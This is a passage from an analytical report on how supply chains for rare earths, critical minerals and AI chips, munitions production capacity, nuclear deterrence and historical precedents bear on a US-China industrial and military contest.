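The mining and magnet shares come from the International Energy Agency, and the refining share comes from its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The US Department of Energy estimated the metal share. There seems to be no comparable figure for robot motors, though Chinese companies make most of the ordinary ones. The US Geological Survey put China's share of mining at nearly 70% in 2024, but it counts all rare earths, not just the four used most in magnets.

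China made only about half of these magnets in 2005. Its share of refining was over 90% in 2023 but has since slipped because new American projects started up and Malaysia produced more, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

A country that mines rare earths still depends on others if it can't refine them. MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine, sent most of its concentrate to China for years because it had nowhere else to refine it. Goujon and colleagues add that China's factories buy over half of the world's magnet rare earths, so a refiner anywhere else is far from most of its customers.

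### Gallium, germanium, graphite and battery metals

China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Goujon and colleagues consider, and since 2020 it has supplied about 90% of the growth in cobalt, graphite and rare earths. In *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT puts China's share of refining at 94% for battery-grade graphite, 76% for cobalt and 74% for lithium.

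Gallium is used in radar and fast power electronics, and China refines over 90% of it. Producers get it mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, so supply doesn't rise quickly when the price does. Germanium, of which China produces about 79%, is essential for the cores of optical fibres, and the IEA says fibre makers have few substitutes. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack, so a germanium shortage could slow data centres as well as factories.

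China is much weaker in mining. It produces only 2% to 8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel ore, though its companies own many mines abroad. Owning a mine in Africa wouldn't help much if a hostile navy stopped the ships. The countries with the ore can also restrict exports. According to the IEA, cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo limited exports. An industrial explosion would need enormous amounts of copper for motors and power lines, so this weakness could matter more than it does now.

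### How China has used its controls

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested its captain. Traders soon reported that Chinese rare earths had stopped reaching Japan. China denied ordering an embargo, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (King and Armstrong, 2013) found no uniform drop in imports at Japanese ports. But China had already cut its export quotas for every country that summer, and some prices rose about tenfold by mid-2011.

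Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths and refines them in Malaysia. It also worked with manufacturers to use less of them, and its demand fell 30% below the 2010 level. Prices then collapsed, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. The bankruptcy still worries investors, because a new refinery can fail if China starts selling freely again.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. In May it exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected Tesla's Optimus robot, because China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. China later granted more licences and exports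 recovered.

In October 2025, China announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths and some battery materials and processing equipment. The controls also covered foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Goujon and colleagues think that China might be unable to enforce this rule widely, but that threatening to use it against particular companies could be enough to influence other governments.

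The IEA estimates that the full controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure includes the whole value of cars, electronics and other products that might not be made because a small part is missing, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

The threat won concessions. In November 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States lowered tariffs and paused a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licensing that began in April 2025 has stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

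China has treated gallium, germanium and antimony in a similar way. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, suspended the ban a year later, and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. It still forbids sales to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Some trade got around the original ban. In 2025, Reuters found that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban began.

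The two governments are still negotiating. The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China objected but didn't end the suspension. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

### China's shortage of chips

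The United States has blocked sales of its most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

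Memory is currently the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made from stacks of memory chips, and China makes very little of it. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which the company had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

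SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about processors. It forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Both forecasts can be right, since processors are of limited use without fast memory.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then works out which chips Huawei probably installed. It concludes that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top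 of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Chips limit China's computing capacity more than buildings or electricity do. China's data centres of all kinds have over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing, but Goujon and colleagues still expect China to have enough power in 2030 to match American computing capacity, if it could get the chips.

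The shortage has pushed Chinese AI companies towards Huawei. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), which is not a strong source, reports that DeepSeek also plans to install 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. That is about half the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would provide about as much computing power as Horinger. Huawei has so few AI chips to spare that it has shelved its plans to sell them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

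The importance of these chips to an industrial explosion depends on how many machines they could run. Binder's $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers, and its price suggests that it contains eight chips like the H100. If so, Huawei's 2026 output could support enough robots to replace 14 million workers, about a seventh of China's manufacturing employees. The Dwarkesh Podcast host's guess of a million AI workers per gigawatt gives a figure closer to one million. On either estimate, China could build robots faster than it could supply them with good AI, unless the robots could run on much simpler chips.

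American policy could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the American rule of 16 November is meant to limit. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to offer large amounts of computing to Chinese clients, and exporters need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

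In October 2026 China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The controls would do little to slow American industry, which has better models of its own. They might matter more to factories elsewhere that rely on Chinese models and want the next version.

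China also has some power over simpler chips. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports from the company's packaging plant in Guangdong, and Honda had to stop work at a factory in Mexico. Robots need many such chips, and few manufacturers keep large stocks of them.

### New refineries and magnet plants

Several companies are building magnet plants outside China. The table gives capacities and dates as the companies announced them.

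| Plant | Magnets a year at planned capacity | Start |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Fort Worth, Texas | 1,000 tonnes, later 3,000 | Late 2025 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Narva, Estonia | 2,000 tonnes | September 2025 |
| eVAC Magnetics, Sumter, South Carolina | about 2,000 tonnes | Late 2025 |
| MP Materials, Northlake, Texas | about 7,000 tonnes | 2028 |

At their initial capacities, the three earlier plants would make about 5,000 tonnes a year, less than a tenth of the 58,000 tonnes China exported in 2024. Refining has also progressed. In 2025, Lynas became the first company to separate dysprosium and terbium commercially outside China, at its Malaysian plant.

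According to the IEA, all the existing and announced projects outside China could mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refineries would handle less than 40,000 tonnes, and metal and magnet plants only about 18,000. Magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so 18,000 tonnes would be enough to make roughly 60,000 tonnes of magnets. If all these projects go ahead, China's share of refining would fall to 70% by 2035. In June 2026, the G7 countries agreed that no outside country should control more than 60% of the supply by 2030. If they meant world supply, they will probably miss that target by a long way.

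China can also slow the new plants directly. In June 2026 it put the American companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export control list, which may make it harder for them to buy Chinese equipment. Only one company outside China supplies the machines that spread dysprosium thinly along the grains of a magnet, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

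### How long substitution would take

An average rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop, and some processing equipment takes several years to arrive. But the IEA estimates that $60 billion over ten years would be enough to meet demand outside China, less than a quarter of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona. Refineries cost about 50% more to operate outside China on average, but buyers could afford that, because tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car and probably less than 1% to the cost of a humanoid robot.

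China's task looks harder. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. ASML's best machines have over 100,000 parts, many from suppliers that make nothing similar for anyone else. China has already spent far more on chips than the $60 billion a new magnet supply would cost.

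Stockpiles could help both sides for a while. The IEA puts the net cost of holding a year's worth of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China at around $200 million, which is very little compared with the possible losses. But if use doubled every year, a one-year stock would last only about nine months. A country that suddenly started building robots by the million would exhaust it much sooner.

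The first robots would need a manageable amount of magnets, though. If a humanoid contains about 3.5 kilograms of magnets, as analysts often assume, the roughly three million robots needed to replace America's factory workers would take 10,500 tonnes. The two MP Materials plants together should eventually make about that much each year. But building 20 million humanoids a year would take 70,000 tonnes, more than plants outside China are likely to make in 2035, and carmakers would want those magnets too. A lack of magnets might not stop the United States from automating its existing factories, but it could severely limit growth after that.

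AI would probably speed up the search for new magnets more than it would help China copy ASML's machines. In 2024, the British company Materials Nexus said it had used AI to design a magnet without rare earths in three months. A promising new magnet still has to withstand heat and years of use, and someone has to build a plant to make it. Designers can also use weaker magnets, or none, if they accept heavier motors, which is easy in a conveyor belt but awkward in a robot's wrist. China has a strong incentive to use AI to get more from each chip, and it could do so, but better software wouldn't give it the memory it lacks.

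### What the controls cost the countries that use them

When either country withholds its products, it loses business and gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. In April 2026, dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which makes new plants easier to finance. Governments of rich countries promised about $65 billion for critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have not yet paid out much of it. The United States has given up chip sales worth billions of dollars a year, and Huawei now faces little foreign competition at home.

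So far, fear of retaliation has kept each side from cutting the other off completely, but it might not in an industrial explosion. A government that expected to pull ahead within two years would worry less about losing customers or encouraging competitors ten years from now. If it had stockpiled enough of what it needed, it could cut off its rival's supplies early, when a delay of even a few months would help it most.

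## Turning factories into weapons

A large industrial base helps in a war only if its factories can make weapons in time. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several countries have tried to raise arms production quickly, with very uneven results. Russia says its drone output rose about tenfold in a year. A new American shell plant made nothing usable in almost two years. The military advantage China would get from its factories therefore depends a lot on which weapons a war would require.

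### The claim that China can build 200 times as many ships

The widely quoted claim that China has over 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated online in July 2023. Trevithick reports in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* that the slide put Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at under 100,000, a ratio of at least 232.

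Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, and most of the volume Chinese yards build is in merchant ships. So the ratio mainly reflects how close the United States has come to not building merchant ships at all. A navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the slide drew on public sources and wasn't a thorough study of China's commercial shipbuilding. It is also unclear how many American commercial yards the slide covered.

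The gap in warships is far smaller. The Pentagon expected China's navy to grow from 395 ships in 2025 to 435 in 2030, while the US Navy planned to stay at about 295. About 70% of China's warships date from after 2010, compared with about 25% of America's, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*. American warships are larger on average.

In a long war, merchant yards could still repair damaged warships and replace sunken transports, and over 50 Chinese dry docks are big enough for an aircraft carrier. But the yards couldn't build many more destroyers without more radars, missile launchers and naval engines, which come from specialised suppliers. America's allies also have large yards. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships that China doesn't, and in 2025 South Korea promised to invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding.

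### What the two countries make in a year

The submarine figures in the table come from CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. The missile figures are May 2026 estimates from Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The shell figures come from the Pentagon's inspector general, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). THAAD and Patriot interceptors shoot down incoming missiles.

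| Weapon | Recent American output | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia-class attack submarines | 1.2 a year | 2 a year |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | under 200 a year | over 1,000 a year |
| THAAD interceptors | 96 a year | 400 a year |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors | about 650 a year | 2,000 a year |
| 155-millimetre artillery shells | 36,000 a month | 100,000 a month |

China doesn't publish its missile output. The best public clue is the Pentagon's estimate of China's stock of medium-range ballistic missiles, which rose by about 300 between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Pentagon's yearly report on China's forces. Some of that rise may reflect better intelligence instead of new missiles. If American forces fired three interceptors at each missile, as they have done recently, they would need 900 interceptors to stop 300 more missiles. That is more than nine years of THAAD production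 at the current rate, although American forces could also use other types of interceptor.

Measured by sales, however, the United States is ahead. Among the world's 100 largest arms companies, the American ones sold $334 billion of arms and military services in 2024 and the Chinese ones $88 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms trade. Chinese weapons are generally cheaper, so sales probably understate how many China makes.

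### Why civilian factories can't switch at once

A car factory has no way to make the explosive that fills an artillery shell, even though the shell's body, a hollow piece of forged steel, might seem easy for it to produce. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and a 2024 slide from NDIA, an American defence industry association, listed approved suppliers in Poland, Australia and India. Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that an army official said in 2024 that starting up production of explosives and propellants was still difficult even with enough money.

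Missiles also need rocket motors. To make one, workers mix solid fuel, pour it into a casing and leave it to harden. A crack in the fuel can make the motor explode. CSIS reports that the United States has too few suppliers of these motors and of missile castings and sensors. A new supplier must also prove its parts are safe, because a faulty shell can kill the crew firing it.

Past orders for most missiles were also too small to justify a bigger production line. Over the past decade, the Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks and 225 Patriot interceptors a year. After Congress funds a larger order, officials need months to sign a contract, and the first missile often arrives about three years later. If Congress funds the 785 Tomahawks in the 2027 budget request, deliveries should begin in March 2030.

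Robots could shorten some of these delays by building machine tools and explosives plants faster. They wouldn't help with slow contracts or cautious buyers, though a government at war might drop many of its rules.

### Shell production since 2022

In 2022 the US Army was making about 14,000 of its standard 155-millimetre shells a month, and it set out to reach 100,000 by October 2025. An official said in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (June 2025) that the army would reach that target only a few months late. By March 2026, output had reached just 36,000 a month. The army had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

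Almost half of the shortfall came from one plant. The army paid $469 million for a highly automated factory in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in May 2024 and was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. By March 2026, it had made none that met the army's requirements. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, explains that the contractor, General Dynamics, had adapted machinery for an older shell, which is slightly shorter and lighter. The army knew this was risky but expected it to be quicker than ordering new machinery. General Dynamics now plans to replace the equipment.

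This failure happened even though General Dynamics had made shell bodies in Scranton, Pennsylvania, for 20 years. The plant there was also making only 15,000 a month instead of the planned 35,000, because of trouble upgrading old equipment. Filling the shells should soon be easier than forging them, since the army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027.

Europe seems to have done better, although the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 and delivered only about half on time. Its defence commissioner said in 2025 that Europe's yearly capacity would rise from 300,000 shells before the war to about two million by the end of that year. Germany's Rheinmetall opened a large new plant in August 2025, about 18 months after breaking ground, and expected to need until 2027 to reach its full rate of 350,000 shells a year.

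American output has doubled about every three years since the war began, and European capacity about every 17 months. Capacity is easier to raise than output, so the real difference in growth is probably smaller. Even so, Europe's pace shows that an old-fashioned heavy industry can grow almost as fast as Binder expects a whole automated economy to grow, at least when the industry is small and can use steel and machinery made by others.

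Russia made more shells than either. NATO estimated in 2024 that Russia was producing about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, seven times what the United States made two years later, although Russia's economy was less than a tenth as large. Russia had kept many Soviet arms plants and could run them day and night. Military output early in an industrial explosion might likewise depend more on which specialised plants a country already had than on the total size of its industry.

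### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Vladimir Putin said that Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and would make ten times as many in 2024, which would mean doubling production every three to four months. Ukraine aimed for a million in 2024 and says it made about two million. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate, but CSIS also reports that each country has been making hundreds of thousands a month.

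The most common type is a small drone with four propellers, which a pilot steers into a target while watching through its camera. It costs around $500 and uses much the same motors, batteries and circuit boards as a hobbyist's racing drone. Workshops can assemble it by hand and attach an existing grenade. Soldiers tell the makers within days what failed. The makers need no forges or rocket motors, and they can sell a new design without years of required tests.

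Most of the parts came from China, so the civilian industry that converted to war production was largely Chinese. Drones made entirely from Ukrainian parts were still so unusual in March 2025 that the Ukrainian company Vyriy made the news by delivering 1,000 of them. China can also refuse to sell parts. After it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. American law already bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese cameras, radios or flight controllers, so American companies can't simply copy Ukraine's approach.

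This is good evidence that the largest industrial base would win, but mainly for weapons made from consumer electronics. The small drones usually fly less than 20 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. They could help defend Taiwan's beaches, but attacking ships further out would take larger drones or missiles, which are harder to make in such numbers.

### How long American munitions would last

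CSIS has run several war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which players command each side's forces and a set of rules determines the results. The American side used up some types of long-range missile within the first week, and Taiwan used all of its anti-ship cruise missiles.

A country can run out of a type of missile without losing the war. In CSIS's best-known war game, from January 2023, the invasion failed in most of the 24 rounds, although the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft. American submarines did great damage because Chinese forces had trouble finding them. A shortage of missiles would matter more in a war that lasted months.

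US munitions stocks are smaller now. In 2026, the United States fought a 39-day air and missile campaign against Iran and fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks. It used about half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Cancian and Park expect the Tomahawk stock to recover only in late 2030, and they see a "window of vulnerability" until the depleted stocks recover. *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) reported that in November 2026 some stocks were in good shape but a few were critically short.

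*Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein, 2026) calculates how many land-based interceptors the United States would need against China. It multiplies China's estimated stock of each type of missile by the number of interceptors American forces would fire per missile, then adds 30% for mistakes and poor information.

| | Patriot PAC-3 MSE | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Current stock | 1,500 | 200 |
| Needed in the worst case | 19,370 | 5,525 |
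| Needed on optimistic assumptions | 7,082 | 1,394 |

The worst case is very unlikely, because it requires China to fire every missile it has at a defended target. In the optimistic case, half of China's missiles never need intercepting, American forces fire fewer interceptors at each of the rest, and navy ships help. Even then, the United States has about a fifth of the Patriot interceptors and a seventh of the THAAD interceptors it would need.

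On the optimistic estimate, closing the gap in Patriot interceptors would take almost nine years at today's output, even if allies received none. At the target of 2,000 a year, it would take less than three years. It would also take about three years if output started at today's level and doubled every year, because most of the interceptors would be made near the end. An industrial explosion could therefore end the shortage, but probably too late for a war fought in the explosion's first two years.

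### Orders for cheaper and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has asked for far more missiles in its 2027 budget, including 3,203 Patriot interceptors, and has signed agreements with manufacturers to expand their plants. CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* judges the budget necessary but insufficient.

Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Ammo*, argue that the United States can't build enough of these complex weapons within two years and should buy cheap drones and missiles in large numbers instead. Several programmes are already under way:

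- A programme called Gauntlets has $1 billion to buy 300,000 short-range drones and aims to bring the price down to $2,300 each. Ukraine or Russia could probably make that many in a month or two.
- LUCAS is a $35,000 copy of an Iranian attack drone, with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. American forces used small numbers of it against Iran.
- Castelion, an American start-up, has agreed to make at least 500 of its Blackbeard hypersonic missiles a year, at under $300,000 each once it reaches full production, according to the New York Post (2026).

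The admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific wants to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons if China invades, to gain about a month for other forces to arrive. This plan, known as Hellscape, requires the drones to be near Taiwan before the war starts. Doshi and colleagues found that in August 2026, more than 90% of the money a 2025 law gave the Pentagon for cheap weapons of this kind was still unspent.

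### More weapons or better ones

Cheap autonomous weapons should favour whoever can produce the most. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender that used one against every $35,000 drone would soon run out of money or interceptors. The US Army has ordered 13,000 cheaper interceptor systems at about $15,000 each, but a contest between cheap drones and cheap interceptors also depends on mass production. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) attributes America's shrinking military advantage over China to its inability to produce enough weapons, not to a lack of innovation.

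Better AI could make each weapon more effective. The British research institute RUSI estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, often because of jamming. If AI could guide nearly all of them to a target without a radio link, the same number of drones would score 2.5 to 5 times as many hits, which could make up for having far fewer drones than the enemy.

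However, this gain has a limit, because a drone can't do better than hit its target every time. If China's guidance software reached the same standard six to 12 months later, the advantage in numbers would return. The gains from using AI to plan a war have a less clear limit. AI could identify the few ships an invasion depended on, or break into the network that a million enemy drones relied on. A modest lead in AI would probably not make up for having far fewer drones, but a very large one might.

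The AI leader would do best if its lead also gave it more factories, because it could then have both better weapons and more of them.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit

A country that is losing the industrial race can fall back on nuclear weapons. The United States relied on them in the 1950s, when it threatened massive retaliation because it couldn't match the Soviet army in central Europe. SIPRI estimates that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030.

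More factories wouldn't easily overcome this threat. Suppose 300 warheads were heading for American cities. A defence that stopped 99% of them would let three through on average. If the United States fired three interceptors at each warhead, and each had an independent 90% chance of success, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one warhead got through. Real defences would do worse, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the others. A rich country could afford many more interceptors, but its rival could add cheap decoys.

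Nuclear deterrence therefore limits an industrial advantage more than a large technological one. Davidson's scenario for defeating deterrence with superintelligence depends on new inventions. No number of tanks and drones made by today's methods would be enough.

Nuclear weapons also deter some attacks better than others. China could believably threaten to destroy American cities if the United States invaded, but the same threat over a blockade or a distant island would be less believable, because carrying it out would lead to China's own destruction. A country with many more ships and missiles could therefore still win a limited war over Taiwan or cut off its rival's trade, either of which could slow the rival's industrial growth.

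### Striking before the gap opens

The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a country that expects to fall behind might attack early, even if both sides would be better off with a deal. The rising country can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it is much stronger.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each. The country that is currently stronger would win a war 60% of the time and suffer damage equal to 20 either way, so fighting is worth 40 to it. It expects that in two years it would win only 10% of the time, and fighting would then be worth less than nothing. It therefore has a reason to attack now unless its rival hands over at least 40 in a form that the rival can't take back.

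The risk of nuclear war could remove that reason. If it raised the expected loss from 20 to 70, attacking would make no sense even at today's odds. A government might still attack if it believed its nuclear weapons would soon stop deterring attacks, because waiting would then look worse than war.

Sabotage would be less dangerous than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries would hack or damage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain a decisive lead. An AI leader is easier to sabotage than an industrial leader, because much of its computing power is in a few large data centres, while China's factories are spread across thousands of sites. A rival would also have some time to decide whether to act, since energy production would take years to double at first and satellites could detect the construction of new power plants.

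## Industrial mass and technological quality in past wars

The idea that the larger industrial power wins is most closely associated with Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which argues that military power follows economic power in the long run and that long wars between coalitions usually go to the side with more productive resources. Most of the big wars since 1800 fit this fairly well. The Opium Wars are a clear exception, because China had the larger industry but Britain won with much better weapons. People who expect a lead in AI to outweigh a larger industrial base are in effect predicting a similar exception.

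### Shares of world industry

Kennedy took his figures from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who estimated each country's share of world manufacturing back to 1750.

| Year | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 32.8% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 29.8% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 6.2% |

*A History of Western Society*, a textbook that reprints some of Bairoch's estimates, calls the data "far from perfect". The early estimates for China are especially rough because families did most of the spinning and weaving at home and nobody recorded how much they produced.

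The estimates for the eve of the two world wars are more reliable.

| Country | 1913 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Germany | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| Britain | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| France | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.4% | – |
| Japan | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Italy | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In 1914 Britain, France and Russia together had about 1.5 times as much industry as Germany and Austria-Hungary. They fought for three years without winning, and then Russia collapsed. After the United States joined, the Allies had 2.8 times as much industry as their enemies, even without Russia, and they won the next year. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had about 2.5 times as much as Germany, Japan and Italy.

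China's manufacturing value added today is 1.6 times America's, and the widest American coalition's is about 1.8 times China's. Both ratios are closer to the one that led to a stalemate in 1914 than to the ones that led to victory in the world wars.

### Subtracting what a country consumes

A large economy may provide little military power if its people need most of what they produce. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, notes that Britain's colonies in 1913 had eight times Britain's population and about the same total output, but contributed little to the First World War because most of that output went on keeping people alive. Across twenty countries in the two world wars, he finds that prewar income per person explains about three fifths of the variation in how output changed during wartime.

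The political scientist Michael Beckley built a measure of power on this idea in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argues that a country can use against a rival only the resources left after subtracting what it uses up in production, what its people need to live, and what it spends on keeping order and guarding its borders, and that GDP leaves out these subtractions.

Suppose country A has 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, and country B has 20 million who each produce $4,000. A's economy is larger, at $100 billion against $80 billion. But if each person needs $700 a year to live on, A has $30 billion to spare and B has $66 billion.

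Historical data on these costs are too patchy to subtract them directly, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough substitute. He compares this measure with GDP alone and with a widely used index that combines population, urban population, steel output, energy use, troops and military spending. He tests all three on long rivalries, such as those between Britain and China and between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on about two centuries of wars and lesser military disputes. The side that scored higher on his measure won roughly 70% of the disputes and nearly 80% of the wars. The other two measures did worse, though the side that scored higher on either one still won more than half the time.

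Beckley's measure is crude, and its estimate of the balance between the United States and China today depends heavily on the exchange rate. At market rates, the American economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's and has about a quarter as many people to support, so the formula makes the United States about nine times as powerful. At purchasing power parity, where China's economy is larger, the formula makes the United States only a little more than twice as powerful.

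An industrial explosion would also weaken the reason for subtracting costs. If output in both of the imaginary countries grew tenfold while each person still needed $700, A would have $930 billion to spare and B $786 billion, so the larger producer would be ahead again. Beckley's argument counts against China mainly at the start, while feeding, housing and employing 1.4 billion people still takes up much of its output.

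### How armies use what they have

Another political scientist, Stephen Biddle, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that material strength matters less than how armies use it. Since about 1914, firepower has been so deadly that troops who cross open ground together are likely to die. Armies survive by spreading out, hiding, and moving in small groups while other troops fire to make the enemy take cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another, and commanders keep reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They are hard to learn, and some governments don't trust junior officers with the independence they require.

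As weapons improve, they do more and more damage to armies that haven't mastered these methods, but much less to armies that have. Biddle found that the usual measures of national capability predict the winners of wars about as well as a coin flip. Beckley got better predictions, partly because he and Biddle tested different measures on different sets of wars.

Biddle's argument changes the interpretation of the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the value of a technological lead. Before the war, even the most accurate prominent forecast of American casualties was more than double the actual number, and most were over ten times too high. The forecasters knew what weapons each side had, but in Biddle's view they didn't foresee how badly the Iraqis would use theirs, which left Iraqi troops exposed to the full effect of American technology. A more skilful army with the same equipment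 would probably have lost too, while inflicting many more casualties on the coalition.

However, his theory is about armies fighting for territory on land. It applies less well to a war over Taiwan, since ships have few places to hide in a strait.

### The Opium Wars

In 1839 the Chinese government destroyed a large stock of British-owned opium in Guangzhou, and Britain went to war. Interpolating between Bairoch's estimates for 1830 and 1860 suggests that China manufactured roughly twice as much as Britain at the time. China also had about 800,000 soldiers on paper, while Britain sent some 12,000 troops, many of them Indian, along with its navy.

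Much of the Chinese army still used matchlocks, guns fired with a smouldering cord that rain could put out. Cannon in the coastal forts were often fixed in place, so they couldn't follow a moving ship. The British had the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could go up shallow rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships into position. In July 1842 they captured Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crosses the Yangtze. China accepted British terms the following month. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, a British and French force of under 20,000 men occupied Beijing.

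China's industry was little help in the Opium Wars because it consisted largely of hand looms, spinning wheels and small workshops, which couldn't make steam engines or modern guns. On Bairoch's index of industry per person, where Britain in 1900 is 100, Britain scored 64 in 1860 and China scored 4. China's government also collected little tax, and by the second war it was fighting the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. Technology therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but so few British troops probably couldn't have won without it.

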